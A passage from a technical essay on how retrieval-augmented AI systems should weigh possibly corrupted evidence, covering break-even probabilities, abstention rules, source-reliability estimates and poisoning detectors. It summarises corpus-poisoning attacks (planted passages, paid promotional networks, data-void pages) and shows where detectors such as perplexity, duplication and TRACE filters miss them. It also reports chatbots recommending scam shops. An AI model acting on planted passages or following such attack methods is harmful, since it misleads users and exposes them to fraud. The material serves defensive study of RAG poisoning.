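Suppose h is 1 and every error Qwen made with corrupted documents was a planted answer, so that a is about 0.70. Qwen's threshold then halves, from 0.24 to 0.12. On the same assumptions, Claude Opus 4.6's threshold falls from 0.84 to 0.42. If the extra harm is instead ten times the value of a correct answer, Qwen should stop using the documents once π passes about 2%.

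Counting every error as a repeated planted claim gives the highest possible a. But when a model writes its own answer instead of picking an option, many failures are refusals or unrelated mistakes. With all three passages altered, Fasolino's model repeated a planted claim in 15% of its answers, although it failed far more often. If a were 0.25 for Qwen, its threshold with h = 1 would be 0.18.

A test should therefore record planted answers separately from other errors. *RAG-Stress* (2026), a different benchmark from *RAGStress*, does this with a "misleading rate". Among questions the model answers correctly on its own, this is the share for which its response to altered evidence contains the false answer and not the right one. The rate may understate *a* because it leaves out questions for which the model has no answer of its own.

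### When the system can decline to answer

An operator may prefer no answer to a probable mistake. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs λ points and abstaining earns 0. An answer with probability q of being right has an expected score of q − λ(1 − q). He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, show that this is above zero only if

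q > λ / (1 + λ)

If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, the system should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. If a wrong answer loses 9 points, the threshold is 90%. Abstaining can also have a payoff, b, which might be positive if a person takes over the question, or negative if the user leaves. The system should then answer only if q, the probability that its answer is right, is above (λ + b) / (1 + λ), where λ is the number of points a wrong answer loses.

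The rule goes back to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) points out that it does not require an exact probability. If the threshold is 0.8, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision.

With two sources, the system picks the one with the higher expected accuracy and answers only if that accuracy passes the threshold. If closed-book accuracy is below the threshold, the system never falls back on the closed-book answer. For example, if a mistake loses 9 points, the threshold is 90%. Qwen's closed-book accuracy of 83% is too low, while its retrieved answer passes as long as π is below 0.14. Above that, the system should abstain. If a mistake loses 3 points, the threshold is 75%. The closed-book answer is then good enough, and the system switches to it when π reaches 0.24, as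 before.

Llama's closed-book accuracy is too low to justify answering from memory, even if a mistake loses only 1 point. Llama should use the documents until π reaches 0.68 and then abstain, so its break-even value of 0.79 no longer matters.

These examples use averages over all the questions. A system that estimates q for each question will do better, because it can still answer the ones it is likely to get right. Pham Van and Tran's system answered only when its estimated chance of being right was above one half. This policy scored higher than always answering at every setting of π they tried, by 3 to 6 points on the knowledge-graph questions and 1 to 35 points on ClashEval.

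Language models seldom follow such a rule unprompted. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) attributes this partly to how developers test them. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it reviewed mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing never lowers a model's expected score. The paper proposes stating the required confidence and the penalty for wrong answers in the prompt.

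He and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to follow a required confidence level stated in the prompt, which other researchers had tried and failed to do. As the required level rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions the model declined to answer rose from about 19% to about 49%. The accuracy of the answers it did give rose from 68% to 81%, still nine points below the 90% target. Operators should measure the accuracy of a system's answers rather than assume that it meets the target in the prompt.

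### What a perfect detector would add

Suppose a detector always knew whether the evidence was corrupted. The system could use the retrieved answer when the evidence was clean and the closed-book answer when it was not, for an expected accuracy of

(1 − π)c + πp

Without a detector, the system has to use the same source every time. If the probability of corruption is below the break-even point, the system uses the documents, and the detector would add π(p − d) by preventing the losses from corrupted evidence. If the probability is above that point, the system uses the closed-book answer, and the detector would add (1 − π)(c − p) by recovering the gains from clean evidence. Decision theorists call this improvement the expected value of perfect information.

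The detector helps most at the break-even probability, where neither source has an advantage. There it would raise Qwen's accuracy by about 13 points, from 83% to 96%. The largest possible gain is about 12 points for DeepSeek R1 and Llama, 9 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 3 for Claude Opus 4.6. Even a perfect detector adds little accuracy if false documents seldom mislead the model.

The gain is also small when most of the corpus is uncorrupted. If π is 0.05, a perfect detector adds under 3 points for Qwen. The detector is more valuable if planted answers do extra harm. With h = 1 and every error counted as planted, it would add about 6 points.

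A real detector adds less than this limit because it misses some corruption and flags some sound evidence. But the limit applies only to a detector that chooses between the two answers. A detector that found individual false passages could remove them and let the model read the rest, which might add more.

### Letting doubtful evidence count for less

A system that assigns probabilities to the possible answers can use a retrieved passage to adjust them, making smaller adjustments when the passage is more likely to be corrupted, instead of accepting or rejecting the evidence outright.

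*Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) gives a simple case. A source states that a coin has probability s of landing heads. The source is right with probability r, and otherwise its statement carries no information, which leaves one half as the best guess. The best prediction is a weighted average of the two:

rs + (1 − r)/2

If the source states 0.9, the prediction is 0.86 when r is 0.9, 0.70 when r is 0.5 and 0.54 when r is 0.1.

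A corrupted passage about a fact is different, because it gives a wrong answer instead of no information. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, work out Bayes' rule for this situation. When a passage gives a certain answer, the odds of that answer against each alternative should be multiplied by

(1 − π) / (πν)

Here ν is the probability that a corrupted passage gives this particular wrong answer. If a question has four options and errors are spread evenly over the three wrong ones, ν is 1/3 and the multiplier is 3(1 − π)/π.

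Suppose a model must choose which of four years Tokyo Disneyland opened in. On its own, it assigns a probability of 80% to 1983, 10% to 1979, and 5% to each of the other two years. It then reads a passage that gives the year as 1979.

| π | Odds of 1979 multiplied by | Probability of 1979 | Probability of 1983 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 57 | 86% | 12% |
| 0.20 | 12 | 57% | 38% |
| 0.50 | 3 | 25% | 67% |
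| 0.75 | 1 | 10% | 80% |
| 0.90 | 1/3 | 4% | 86% |

At 0.75, the passage is no more informative than a random pick among the four years. Above 0.75, it is evidence against 1979.

The system should switch from 1983 to 1979 if π is below about 0.27. If the model had been less sure, with 40% on 1983 and 20% on 1979, this threshold would have been 0.6. The threshold therefore varies between questions, even with the same model and corpus.

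A retrieved answer also deserves less weight when an error would be likely to produce that particular answer. If an attacker wants people to believe 1979, or if 1979 is a common mistake, ν may be close to 1. The model in the first example should then switch only if π is below 0.11.

Models do not reliably adjust how much they rely on a source when told how far to trust it. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) gave small Qwen and Gemma models four-option questions with a suggested answer. The models moved towards the suggestion even when the prompt described its source as never right, or as right 25% of the time, which is chance level. A warning not to trust a quoted passage weakened the effect but didn't remove it.

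Kawada and Kellis found a related error in arithmetic tests of nine models. The models gave the prior a weight of 0.20 to 0.65, where Bayes' rule requires 1. With a weight of 0.4, odds of 8 to 1 in favour of 1983 count as only 2.3 to 1. An operator who wants the Bayesian result should calculate it outside the model, from the closed-book probabilities and a separate estimate of π.

### Why the corrupted share is not enough

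For the questions an attacker chooses, π can be far higher than the corrupted share of the corpus. For each test query, *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) added five documents aimed at that query to two scientific and medical collections, where they made up 0.10% to 0.14% of the text. In SciFact, one of the two collections, the search returned at least one planted document for every attacked query. For 54.7% of those queries it also returned relevant evidence, so a model would often have had both to read. The study did not generate answers, so it does not show how often a model would have been misled.

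Accidental errors can also make π higher than the share, because a system reads several passages at once. If 10% of documents have an error that bears on the question, and errors occur independently, the chance that at least one of five retrieved passages has such an error is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. But most errors don't affect the answer. If only one in ten does, the chance of retrieving at least one that affects the answer is about 5%.

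Accuracy isn't a linear function of the share of retrieved passages that are false, either. The formula is linear in π because it assumes two situations, clean and corrupted, each with a fixed accuracy. Going from one false passage to three changes the accuracy within the corrupted situation.

About 79% of the documents retrieved from the mixed corpus in *RAGStress* were corrupted. If accuracy fell linearly with that share, and the four types of corruption were equally common, Qwen would have scored about 73%, but it scored 81.6%. The other four models also beat their linear estimates, by 3 to 9 points, probably because one sound document can make up for several bad ones.

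In Fasolino's test, the damage came early instead, with one altered passage doing about half as much damage as three. The questions with one, two and three altered passages were not all the same, which may explain part of the pattern. Yigit-Sert gave two models the same passages and found that GPT-4o's accuracy declined fairly smoothly as false passages replaced true ones, while Llama 3.1 8B's dropped more sharply when the passages were mixed.

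An operator can allow for this by measuring accuracy separately for each number of false passages. If A(j) is the accuracy with j false passages and P(j) the probability of retrieving that many, the expected accuracy of retrieval is

Σ P(j) · A(j)

Retrieval is worth using if this is higher than p. The simpler formula still works if d is an average over the corrupted cases, weighted by how often each occurs. In the example with a 10% error rate, 80% of the corrupted sets contain only one false passage out of five, so d should come mostly from tests with one false passage. In a targeted attack, most or all of the passages may be false, so d should come from tests with that many. The same model can therefore have a much lower break-even probability for attacks than for accidental errors.

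## Estimating how likely the corpus is to be corrupted

An operator needs an estimate of the corruption probability π to compare with the break-even probability π*. The first estimate has to come from facts about the question and the corpus, before the system looks at the passages. The system can then revise the estimate based on what the passages contain.

A rough estimate of π is often enough. Claude Opus 4.6, with a threshold of 0.84, should use the documents whether π is 0.05 or 0.5, while Qwen3-32B, with a threshold of 0.24, should use them only if π is 0.05.

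### From the corpus to a single question

For a question an attacker has targeted, π can be close to 1 even if only a tiny share of the corpus is corrupted. In *PoisonedRAG* (2025), Zou and colleagues planted five false texts for each targeted question in collections of millions of texts. Those five texts made up at most a few millionths of the collection, yet the systems gave the planted answer more than 90% of the time.

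*Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* planted five documents for one question at a time in the attacks described in the last section. It also planted five for every question at once. The table compares the planted documents' share of the corpus and of the retrieved documents with the share of questions affected, for a retriever that combines word matching with a simple measure of similar meaning.

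| Collection and attack | Planted share of corpus | Planted share of top ten | Attacked questions that retrieved a planted document |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact, one question | 0.10% | 50% | 100% |
| SciFact, all 300 questions | 22% | 63% | 100% |
| NFCorpus, one question | 0.14% | 42% | 91% |
| NFCorpus, all 323 questions | 31% | 62% | 100% |

In SciFact, attacking all 300 questions instead of one raised the planted share of the corpus more than 200-fold, but for a question that was already a target, the planted share of the top ten rose by only 13 percentage points. The wider attack had a much larger effect on the other 299 questions, which went from no planted documents to several.

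The last column is an upper limit on π. The planted documents repeated the question and added an instruction, not a false answer.

A single planted document reached the top ten for every SciFact question and 89% of NFCorpus questions, and the other four mostly pushed out sound evidence. The attacker's knowledge of the question mattered more than the number of documents. On long SciFact questions, documents containing two random words from the question reached the top ten 40% of the time, and documents containing four did so 90% of the time. Questions that many people phrase similarly are therefore easier to attack than unusual ones.

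These results suggest splitting π into parts. Let t be the probability that someone has planted false content for this question, and e the probability that the retriever returns it if so. Let m be the probability that an accidental error in the evidence affects the answer. If attacks and accidents are independent,

π = 1 − (1 − te)(1 − m)

Suppose m is 0.05 and e is 0.9. For a question about a park's opening year, t might be 0.01, which makes π about 0.06. For a question about a bank's phone number, t might be 0.3, which makes π about 0.31. Qwen should use the documents for the first question and not for the second.

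Laboratory attacks can measure e but not t, because the researchers do the planting themselves. Estimates of t have to come from real systems.

### What field measurements show

In September 2026, Podqi, a company that sells brand protection, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy the products of 151 brands. Risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's, according to *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026). A Russian news report, *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026), gives the overall rate as about 9% of 6,795 answers.

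That 9% is not the value of π for shopping questions, because Podqi counted suspected counterfeit sellers and abandoned web addresses as well as fake shops, and counted a site even if the chatbot warned against it. The chatbots recommended the risky site in 57% of the answers it counted, or about 5% of all answers. The models also made up some of the bad addresses, as regional sites for brands that have none, so those addresses did not come from retrieval. Podqi wrote the questions, so the figures don't measure how often real shoppers see such sites.

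Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* gives a lower rate for a narrower kind of corruption. In June 2026, the security company asked four AI search tools about the login pages of several of the largest banks and retail brands. Of the 2,905 answers, 1.7% contained links to sites that attackers controlled. Such links made up 0.28% of all 20,706 links.

The two percentages differ because an answer contained about seven links on average. If each link independently had a 0.28% chance of being malicious, 2.0% of seven-link answers would contain a malicious link, close to the 1.7% that Netcraft found. Even a rate this low can matter, because Qwen's threshold was about 2% in the last section's example, where a planted answer did ten times as much harm as a correct answer did good.

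Both companies counted only what appeared in the answers. A model can retrieve a bad page and leave it out of its answer, so the rate of corrupted retrieval may have been higher.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (*GEOHunter*, 2026) traced cited pages to a business that publishes paid articles for AI assistants to find. They ordered two articles about a fictitious company, then used the accounts that published them to find 1,985 accounts on three Chinese platforms. These accounts had published 466,357 articles that appeared to be paid promotion. The team then asked nine assistants to recommend products in nine categories that the network promotes.

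Of the 1,580 cited pages the team could retrieve, 4.5% came from the network's own accounts. Counting every page that named the promoted brand raises the share to 20%, but some of those pages are genuine coverage. The network's accounts wrote 18% of the pages cited by Baidu's assistant Wenxin and none of those cited by ChatGPT.

These figures give the retrieved share only for questions that the network was already targeting, so they would be too high for questions in general. Paid articles can also be accurate, and Tang and colleagues did not check whether these were. On the other hand, they traced only one network, so articles from its competitors count as ordinary pages.

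In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) measured something closer to e. They invented claims on 56 obscure topics, published one web page for each and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. The page's content or a link to it appeared in 31% of the answers. The rate was 42.3% for pages on an established site or on new sites that the team had submitted to Google by hand. These rates imply that pages on new sites that nobody submitted almost never appeared.

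Every topic in this test had a planted page, so the 31% does not measure how often people plant such pages. The questions also used the invented terms or claims, as if someone had already encouraged the user to look them up.

Other cases show how quickly a planted claim can spread, but not how often this happens. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher in Sweden, invented an eye condition called bixonimania to see whether chatbots would filter it out. NDTV reports that major chatbots were describing it as real within weeks of two fake papers going online. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026) recounts that in March 2026, a televised consumer investigation invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and posted many fake reviews of it online. Major assistants recommended the tracker within days, according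 to Tang and colleagues.

### Adjusting the estimate to the question

A measured rate is a starting point for similar questions. Podqi's rate was 16% for questions about international delivery and regional sites, so an operator should use 16% for such questions instead of the overall 9%. If no one has measured a rate, the operator has to judge from what they know about the corpus and the subject.

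The value of t depends most directly on who can write to the corpus. If only a few employees can edit a company manual, t may be close to zero, leaving mainly accidental errors. Anyone can publish on the open web, as *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (2026) points out in a study of political questions.

But a false page does no harm if the retriever never returns it. When Tang and colleagues asked assistants about promoted products, the assistants cited 13 of the 62 Baijiahao accounts that had promoted them, but only 4 of the 391 Bilibili accounts. Baidu runs both Baijiahao and Wenxin, the assistant that cited the network most. An operator can check the system's retrieval logs for the sites that appear most often and find out who can publish on each.

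Retrieval settings matter too. Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026) tested 432 combinations of settings in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*. Retrieving five passages instead of two raised the chance of retrieving a planted passage by about nine percentage points. Adding a clean copy of the database moved the planted passages down the ranking by about 1.7 places, but planting them in both copies cancelled nearly all of that benefit. A second source therefore lowers π only if an attacker can't easily write to it too.

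Corruption is also more likely when someone gains from a false answer. A fake login page can get a criminal someone's bank password, but nobody makes much money from the wrong opening year for Tokyo Disneyland. People selling ordinary products can gain too. Tang and colleagues found that 96% of the network's articles for smaller clients promoted ordinary consumer goods and services, so any question that ends in a purchase may attract planted content.

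An attacker's task is also easier when there are few reliable pages to compete with. In Podqi's test, risky links appeared about half as often for well-known brands. The British shoe retailer Russell & Bromley no longer had a website after another company absorbed it in early 2026, but shoppers kept looking for one. This gave scammers a strong motive and no official site to compete with. Futurism reports that they put up copies of the old site and ChatGPT recommended them.

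The number of planted pages is a less useful guide. Tang and colleagues found no link between how many articles a client had published and how often assistants named it. Assistants named the client in at least 79% of answers in some product categories and at most 17% in others.

A page's age can raise or lower π. An old page is more likely to be out of date, but readers have had less time to notice errors in a new one. New pages matter most when few others cover the topic, such as in the first hours after a news event. In the data-void tests, search engines indexed pages on the established site within two days. Guerra and colleagues also warn that a new page can dominate the results for terms that writers have stopped using but people still search for.

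A date on a page is weak evidence that the page is current. In 2026, the promotional network put the year in the titles of 51% of its rankings and buying guides on Bilibili. The date when a search engine first indexed the page is harder to fake.

Past audits can replace some of this guesswork. Suppose an operator checks 100 past answers and finds no corrupted evidence behind any of them. If the operator considered every corruption rate equally plausible beforehand, the best estimate of the rate is now about 1%, with a 5% chance that the true rate is above 2.9%.

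A random audit is better at finding accidental errors than attacks. If attackers target one question in 1,000, a random sample of 100 has a 90% chance of including none of them. Operators should therefore sample high-risk subjects, such as payments and medicines, separately and more heavily. They also need to repeat the audits. Podqi's rate of risky sites fell from 12% to 7% between two rounds in the same month. An abandoned web address that is harmless during one audit may also belong to a scammer by the next.

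### Keeping a record for each source

Two questions on the same subject can draw on very different sources, so it helps to estimate each source's reliability separately. Let r be the probability that a claim from a given source is true. A Beta distribution describes the uncertainty about r with two numbers, a and b, which work like counts of true and false claims. The estimate of r is a / (a + b). Each time the operator checks a claim, they add one to a if it was true or to b if it was false.

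The starting values can depend on the type of source. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon assign weights of 0.95 to peer-reviewed work, 0.90 to government pages, 0.75 to established news, 0.50 to blogs, 0.40 to user posts and 0.30 to AI-generated text. They chose these weights by judgement and used them to rank documents, but the weights can also serve as first guesses for r. The examples below count each first guess as ten checks, so a blog starts with a = 5 and b = 5.

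| Source | Starting estimate of r | Claims checked | Found sound | Updated estimate of r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established news site | 0.75 | 20 | 19 | 0.88 |
| Blog with a long record | 0.50 | 20 | 19 | 0.80 |
| Blog with a short record | 0.50 | 2 | 2 | 0.58 |
| New user account | 0.40 | 0 | – | 0.40 |

The estimate for the blog with a long record is (5 + 19) / (10 + 20) = 0.80. After 20 checks, the gap between that blog and the news site has shrunk from 0.25 to 0.08. For the blog with two sound claims out of two, two checks are too few to move the estimate much.

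If an answer depends on a single source, π is 1 − r. Qwen should then use the first blog, where π is 0.20, but not the second, where it is 0.42.

A Beta distribution also shows how uncertain the estimate is. The standard deviation is about 0.07 for the first blog and 0.14 for the second. This uncertainty helps an operator decide which source to check next, but it doesn't affect the choice for a single question, because the expected score depends only on the mean of π.

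Old checks should gradually count for less, since sources change and an attacker may build up a good reputation before adding false claims. One way is to shrink both counts at regular intervals. Suppose the first blog's counts of 24 true and 6 false are halved to 12 and 3, and the next five checks find four false claims. The estimate drops to 0.65, compared with 0.71 if the old checks had kept their full weight.

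Keeping a separate record for each source works badly when sources are disposable. In the promotional network, 68% of the main Bilibili accounts published a promotion as their first article, and more than half of the accounts that joined in 2025 had stopped publishing promotions by the time of the study. Few such accounts would last long enough to build a record. A new account should therefore start from the record of other new accounts on its platform rather than from a neutral 0.50.

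A website's overall record can also mislead. Most of the assistants reached the network's articles through copies on news portals and other sites, so a false claim may appear under a more reputable name. Where possible, the estimate should use the original publisher's record.

### Ranking documents by reliability

A system can also use these estimates to choose which passages to retrieve. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon multiply each document's similarity to the question by the weight for its source type:

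score = similarity × weight

A blog post with a similarity of 0.8 scores 0.40, while a peer-reviewed article with a similarity of 0.6 scores 0.57 and moves ahead of it. The system first retrieves three times as many documents as it needs, so that it has lower-ranked ones to promote.

On ten medical questions, this raised the share of the top five documents that were on topic from 48% to 72%. But the share that were false fell only from 32% to 28%, even though all the false documents had low-rated source types. The false share halved for four questions, stayed the same for four and doubled for two. Lowering the weight of a source type also pushes down its sound documents, which can let a false one move up. Ten questions are too few to show whether the small average drop in the false share was real.

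The method also relies on correct source labels. If an attacker can label a false page as peer-reviewed, that page gets the highest weight. The operator should base the labels on something the attacker doesn't control, such as a verified list of journals.

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon also tested an update rule that raised or lowered a source type's weight by a small fixed amount after each question. Blogs, user posts and AI-generated text kept their starting weights because the rule only updates types that reach the top five. A source type that starts with too low a weight may therefore never have it raised. Checking a few low-ranked sources at random would help. The test also used the true labels as feedback, which a real system would not have.

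### Spreading trust between related documents

Checks cover only a small part of a large corpus. *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Li and Chen, 2026) uses the relations between documents to extend the results of these checks to unchecked documents. Its system, TrustPropRAG, links two documents if they come from the same source, support each other or contradict each other. Another model judges support and contradiction, and each link is weighted by how certain the relation is.

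Every document i gets a trust score τᵢ between 0 and 1. The system chooses all the scores together to make this sum as small as possible:

Σ w(τᵢ − τⱼ)² over supporting or same-source pairs
+ Σ w(τᵢ + τⱼ − 1)² over contradicting pairs
+ Σ (τᵢ − yᵢ)² over checked documents

The first line favours similar scores for documents that support each other. The second favours scores that add up to 1 for documents that contradict each other, so they can't both be highly trusted. The third keeps a checked document's score close to its label y, which is near 1 if the document is reliable and near 0 if it is unreliable.

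Suppose an unchecked page about Tokyo Disneyland supports a page with a trust score of 0.9 and contradicts one with a score of 0.6. The first link pulls the unchecked page's score towards 0.9, and the second pulls it towards 0.4 (1 − 0.6). If the links have weights of 0.9 and 0.3, and the other two scores stay fixed, the unchecked page's score is the weighted average, about 0.78. That score then affects the pages linked to it, with less effect at each further step.

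The system ranks documents by a score weighted 60% on trust and 40% on relevance. Li and Chen tested it on three question sets, planting false documents for half of the questions and labelling 30% of all documents. The share of sound documents in the top five rose from 38–57% to 77–96%, depending on the question set and retriever. Averaged over three models, the share of correct answers was 3 to 11 percentage points higher than with the best competing method.

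Most of the gain came from spreading the labels to other documents. On two of the question sets, the sound share was 51% with ordinary retrieval, 62% when the system applied the labels only to their own documents, and 92% with the full method. In another test, the method still did better than having no labels when 40% of the labels were wrong.

The 92% is probably too optimistic for real collections. These two question sets had no information about sources, so Li and Chen grouped the documents into artificial sources, keeping sound and false documents apart. One label could then show whether a whole group was sound or false, whereas a real source may publish both kinds. Without the source links, the figure was 79%. The collections were also small, with 805 to 1,037 documents each, so labelling 30% took about 240 to 310 labels. Labelling that share is feasible for a company's files but not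 for the web.

Coordinated false pages are harder to detect because they repeat the same claims and so appear to support each other. About 14% of the promotional network's articles had a near-identical title on another account. If nobody has checked any of the coordinated pages and no trusted page contradicts them, the links between them alone can't show that they are false. Once someone labels one page false, though, those links lower the scores of the others.

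Before using a trust score of 0.78 to set π at 0.22, an operator also has to check how often documents with similar scores turn out to be sound, because the score is not itself a probability.

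## Revising the estimate from the passages retrieved

A detector can check the retrieved passages for signs of corruption. Most detectors score each passage, or the whole set, and raise an alarm if the score passes a threshold. How far an alarm should change π depends on how often the detector is wrong.

### What an alarm is worth

The miss rate is the share of corrupted items that a detector lets through, and the false-positive rate is the share of sound items that it wrongly flags. Bayes' rule is simplest to apply to odds, meaning the probability that an item is corrupted divided by the probability that it is sound:

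odds after an alarm = odds before × (1 − miss rate) / false-positive rate

odds after no alarm = odds before × miss rate / (1 − false-positive rate)

The number that multiplies the odds is called the likelihood ratio. If it is 10, alarms are ten times as common on corrupted items as on sound ones. If it is 1, the result leaves the odds unchanged.

Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, tested a filter by Cheng and colleagues that flags passages with uneven wording or an unusual similarity to the question. They ran it on the false passages from *PoisonedRAG*, first with the target question copied at the start of each passage, as in the attack's own code, and then without the question. The last two columns show the results of applying Bayes' rule to a passage with a 2% prior chance of being planted.

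| False passages | Miss rate | False-positive rate | Probability after an alarm | Probability after no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the question copied in | 19.1% | 6.5% | 20% | 0.4% |
| Without it | 76.3% | 6.1% | 7% | 1.6% |

In the first row, the odds start at 0.02/0.98, or about 0.020. The likelihood ratio is 0.809/0.065, or 12.4, so the odds rise to 0.25, which is a probability of 20%. In the second row, the filter doesn't flag most planted passages or most sound ones, so the absence of a flag gives the operator almost no information.

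The false-positive rates in the table come from the same corpus as the miss rates. The filter's average false-positive rate across all four corpora in the study was 9.8%, and using that figure would lower the two results after an alarm to 14% and 5%. An operator should measure the rate on their own corpus.

If this passage alone decides the answer, Qwen3-32B should still use it after an alarm, because even an estimate of 20% is below its break-even probability of 24%. If a planted answer does extra harm equal to the value of one correct answer, that threshold falls to 12%. Qwen should then fall back on its own knowledge after the first alarm, which puts the estimate at 20%, but not after the second, which puts it at 7%. An alarm needs a likelihood ratio of about 16 to lift a 2% estimate past 24%, and about 257 to lift it past Claude Opus 4.6's threshold of 84%.

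These rates are for single passages, and a system usually reads several. If errors are independent, a 6.5% false-positive rate gives a 29% chance of at least one false alarm among five sound passages. If there is a 2% chance that one of the five is planted, an alarm on any of them raises π only to about 6%. Waiting for two alarms works better against an attack that fills the whole set, where two alarms would raise π from 2% to 35%, but it would miss most attacks that use a single passage.

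The starting estimate matters as much as the detector. If the passage had a 30% chance of being planted, as it might for a question about a bank's phone number, an alarm from the first filter would raise that to 84%. For the same reason, a detector's alarms can be much less reliable in use than in a test. *RAGuard* (2026), a layered defence distinct from Cheng and colleagues' filter of the same name, includes a text classifier that caught only about 23% of the planted passages on Natural Questions. About 85% of the passages it flagged were planted, but half of all the passages in that test were planted. If 2% were planted, only about 10% of its alarms would be correct.

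### Odd wording

A language model can measure how unusual a text is. The standard measure, perplexity, comes from the probability the model gives to each token (a word or part of a word) after reading the ones before it:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

A perplexity of 40 means the model's uncertainty about the next token was, on average, the same as in a choice among 40 equally likely tokens.

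Some attackers build a passage token by token to get a high relevance score, and the result is usually gibberish. In *Coverage Is Not Containment*, Pathak and Sharma (2026) measured a median perplexity of about 32,000 for such passages, compared with 41 for ordinary text in the corpus. A filter that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary text caught all of them. But when Pathak and Sharma wrote the false passages as normal prose, the median was 33 and the filter caught none.

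Most attacks that plant a chosen answer now use fluent text. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, ran seven such attacks on Natural Questions with GPT-4o-mini. A perplexity filter changed the attacks' success rates by at most two percentage points, and a filter for passages with unusually long vectors changed them by one.

### Repetition and contradiction

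An attacker who wants to fill the top five results has to plant several passages that make the same claim, often in nearly the same words. A detector can look for such clusters, but it will miss a lone false passage and may flag sound ones, since news sites reprint the same agency report and manuals repeat the same warning. *CleanBase* (2026) points out that wrongly removing a copy does little harm if others remain.

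Planted passages can also be less alike than they appear in tests. In Kumar and Sahaym's experiment, a near-duplicate filter missed 68% of the planted passages when each began with the question it targeted, and 99% when they did not. The first stage of a defence called TrustRAG, which groups passages by similarity, still caught 93% of the planted passages but also removed 15% of the sound ones.

Contradiction between passages is a more direct sign of corruption, because a false passage should disagree with the sound ones about the answer. This works only if the retriever also returns a sound passage. Zhang and colleagues found that for most of their Natural Questions queries, the retriever returned only one passage with the correct answer, so a few planted passages could easily displace it.

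*Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) tested how well two scores based on contrast within the retrieved set detect corruption as the number of planted passages grows. It reports the results as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen corrupted item gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen sound one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Both scores reached 0.999 with one planted passage out of five, but fell to 0.46 when all five were planted. In that case, none of the six detectors in the study caught more than 4 of 96 successful attacks, even with thresholds set to flag 20% of sound sets.

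If planted passages outnumber sound ones, a contradiction detector can remove the sound ones instead. Kumar and Sahaym tested a detector that keeps the largest group of passages that do not contradict each other. On Natural Questions it removed 46% of the sound passages but only 6% of the planted ones, so removal was evidence that a passage was sound. This probably happened because five planted passages that agreed often formed the largest group.

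### The words that drive the answer

*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, a detector that looks for repetition only in the answers that passages support. Planted passages may differ in wording, but they all have to push the model towards the same false answer. TRACE searches for that answer in two steps.

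TRACE first calculates how strongly each token in a passage affects the probability that the model will write "Yes, the answer is:". It uses a gradient, which measures how much the probability changes when the token's vector changes slightly. It ignores punctuation, common words and words from the question, then keeps the five most influential tokens in each passage and joins neighbouring ones into phrases. A phrase becomes a suspect if it appears in at least four passages.

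Second, TRACE repeats the calculation with the suspect phrase in place of "Yes, the answer is:". TRACE raises an alarm if a token from the phrase is among the three most influential tokens in at least three passages. An attack that planted "1979" in five passages about Tokyo Disneyland should trigger both steps, and the alarm would also reveal the planted answer. In tests on three small models, TRACE identified at least part of the planted answer about 81% of the time.

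TRACE needs only the model that will write the answer, but its thresholds stay the same however many passages are retrieved. A phrase is far more likely to appear by chance in four of 20 passages than in four of five. The table shows the effect when each attacked set contains five planted passages. Its last column starts from a π of 2%.

| Passages retrieved | Attacks caught | False-positive rate | π after an alarm |
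|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 88% | 13% | 12% |
| 10 | 99% | 58% | 3.4% |
| 20 | 99% | 85% | 2.3% |

With 20 passages, an alarm from TRACE is almost no evidence of an attack. The absence of an alarm would be strong evidence against this kind of attack, but only 15% of sound sets would pass without one. An operator who retrieves more passages has to raise the thresholds and measure the error rates again.

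TRACE also depends on the attacker planting several passages. It caught 23% of attacks when three of the five passages were planted, and 10% when only one was. Lower thresholds raised detection of single-passage attacks to 68%, but TRACE then identified the planted answer only 8% of the time, so something other than the planted answer probably triggered most of those alarms.

TRACE is least reliable when the evidence is best, because it can mistake agreement among sound passages for an attack. On 17 questions for which at least three sound passages supported the right answer, its false-positive rate was 39%, three times the usual rate. Chen and colleagues recommend using it as a first check to select cases for closer inspection, because false alarms will outnumber correct ones when attacks are rare.

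### The model's internal activity

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. Tan, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *RevPRAG*, suggest that these activations differ depending on whether the model is about to repeat a planted answer or give a correct one. They record the activations at the last token of the prompt and train a small neural network to place examples of the same kind close together. They then give each new answer the label of whichever of 100 labelled examples is nearest.

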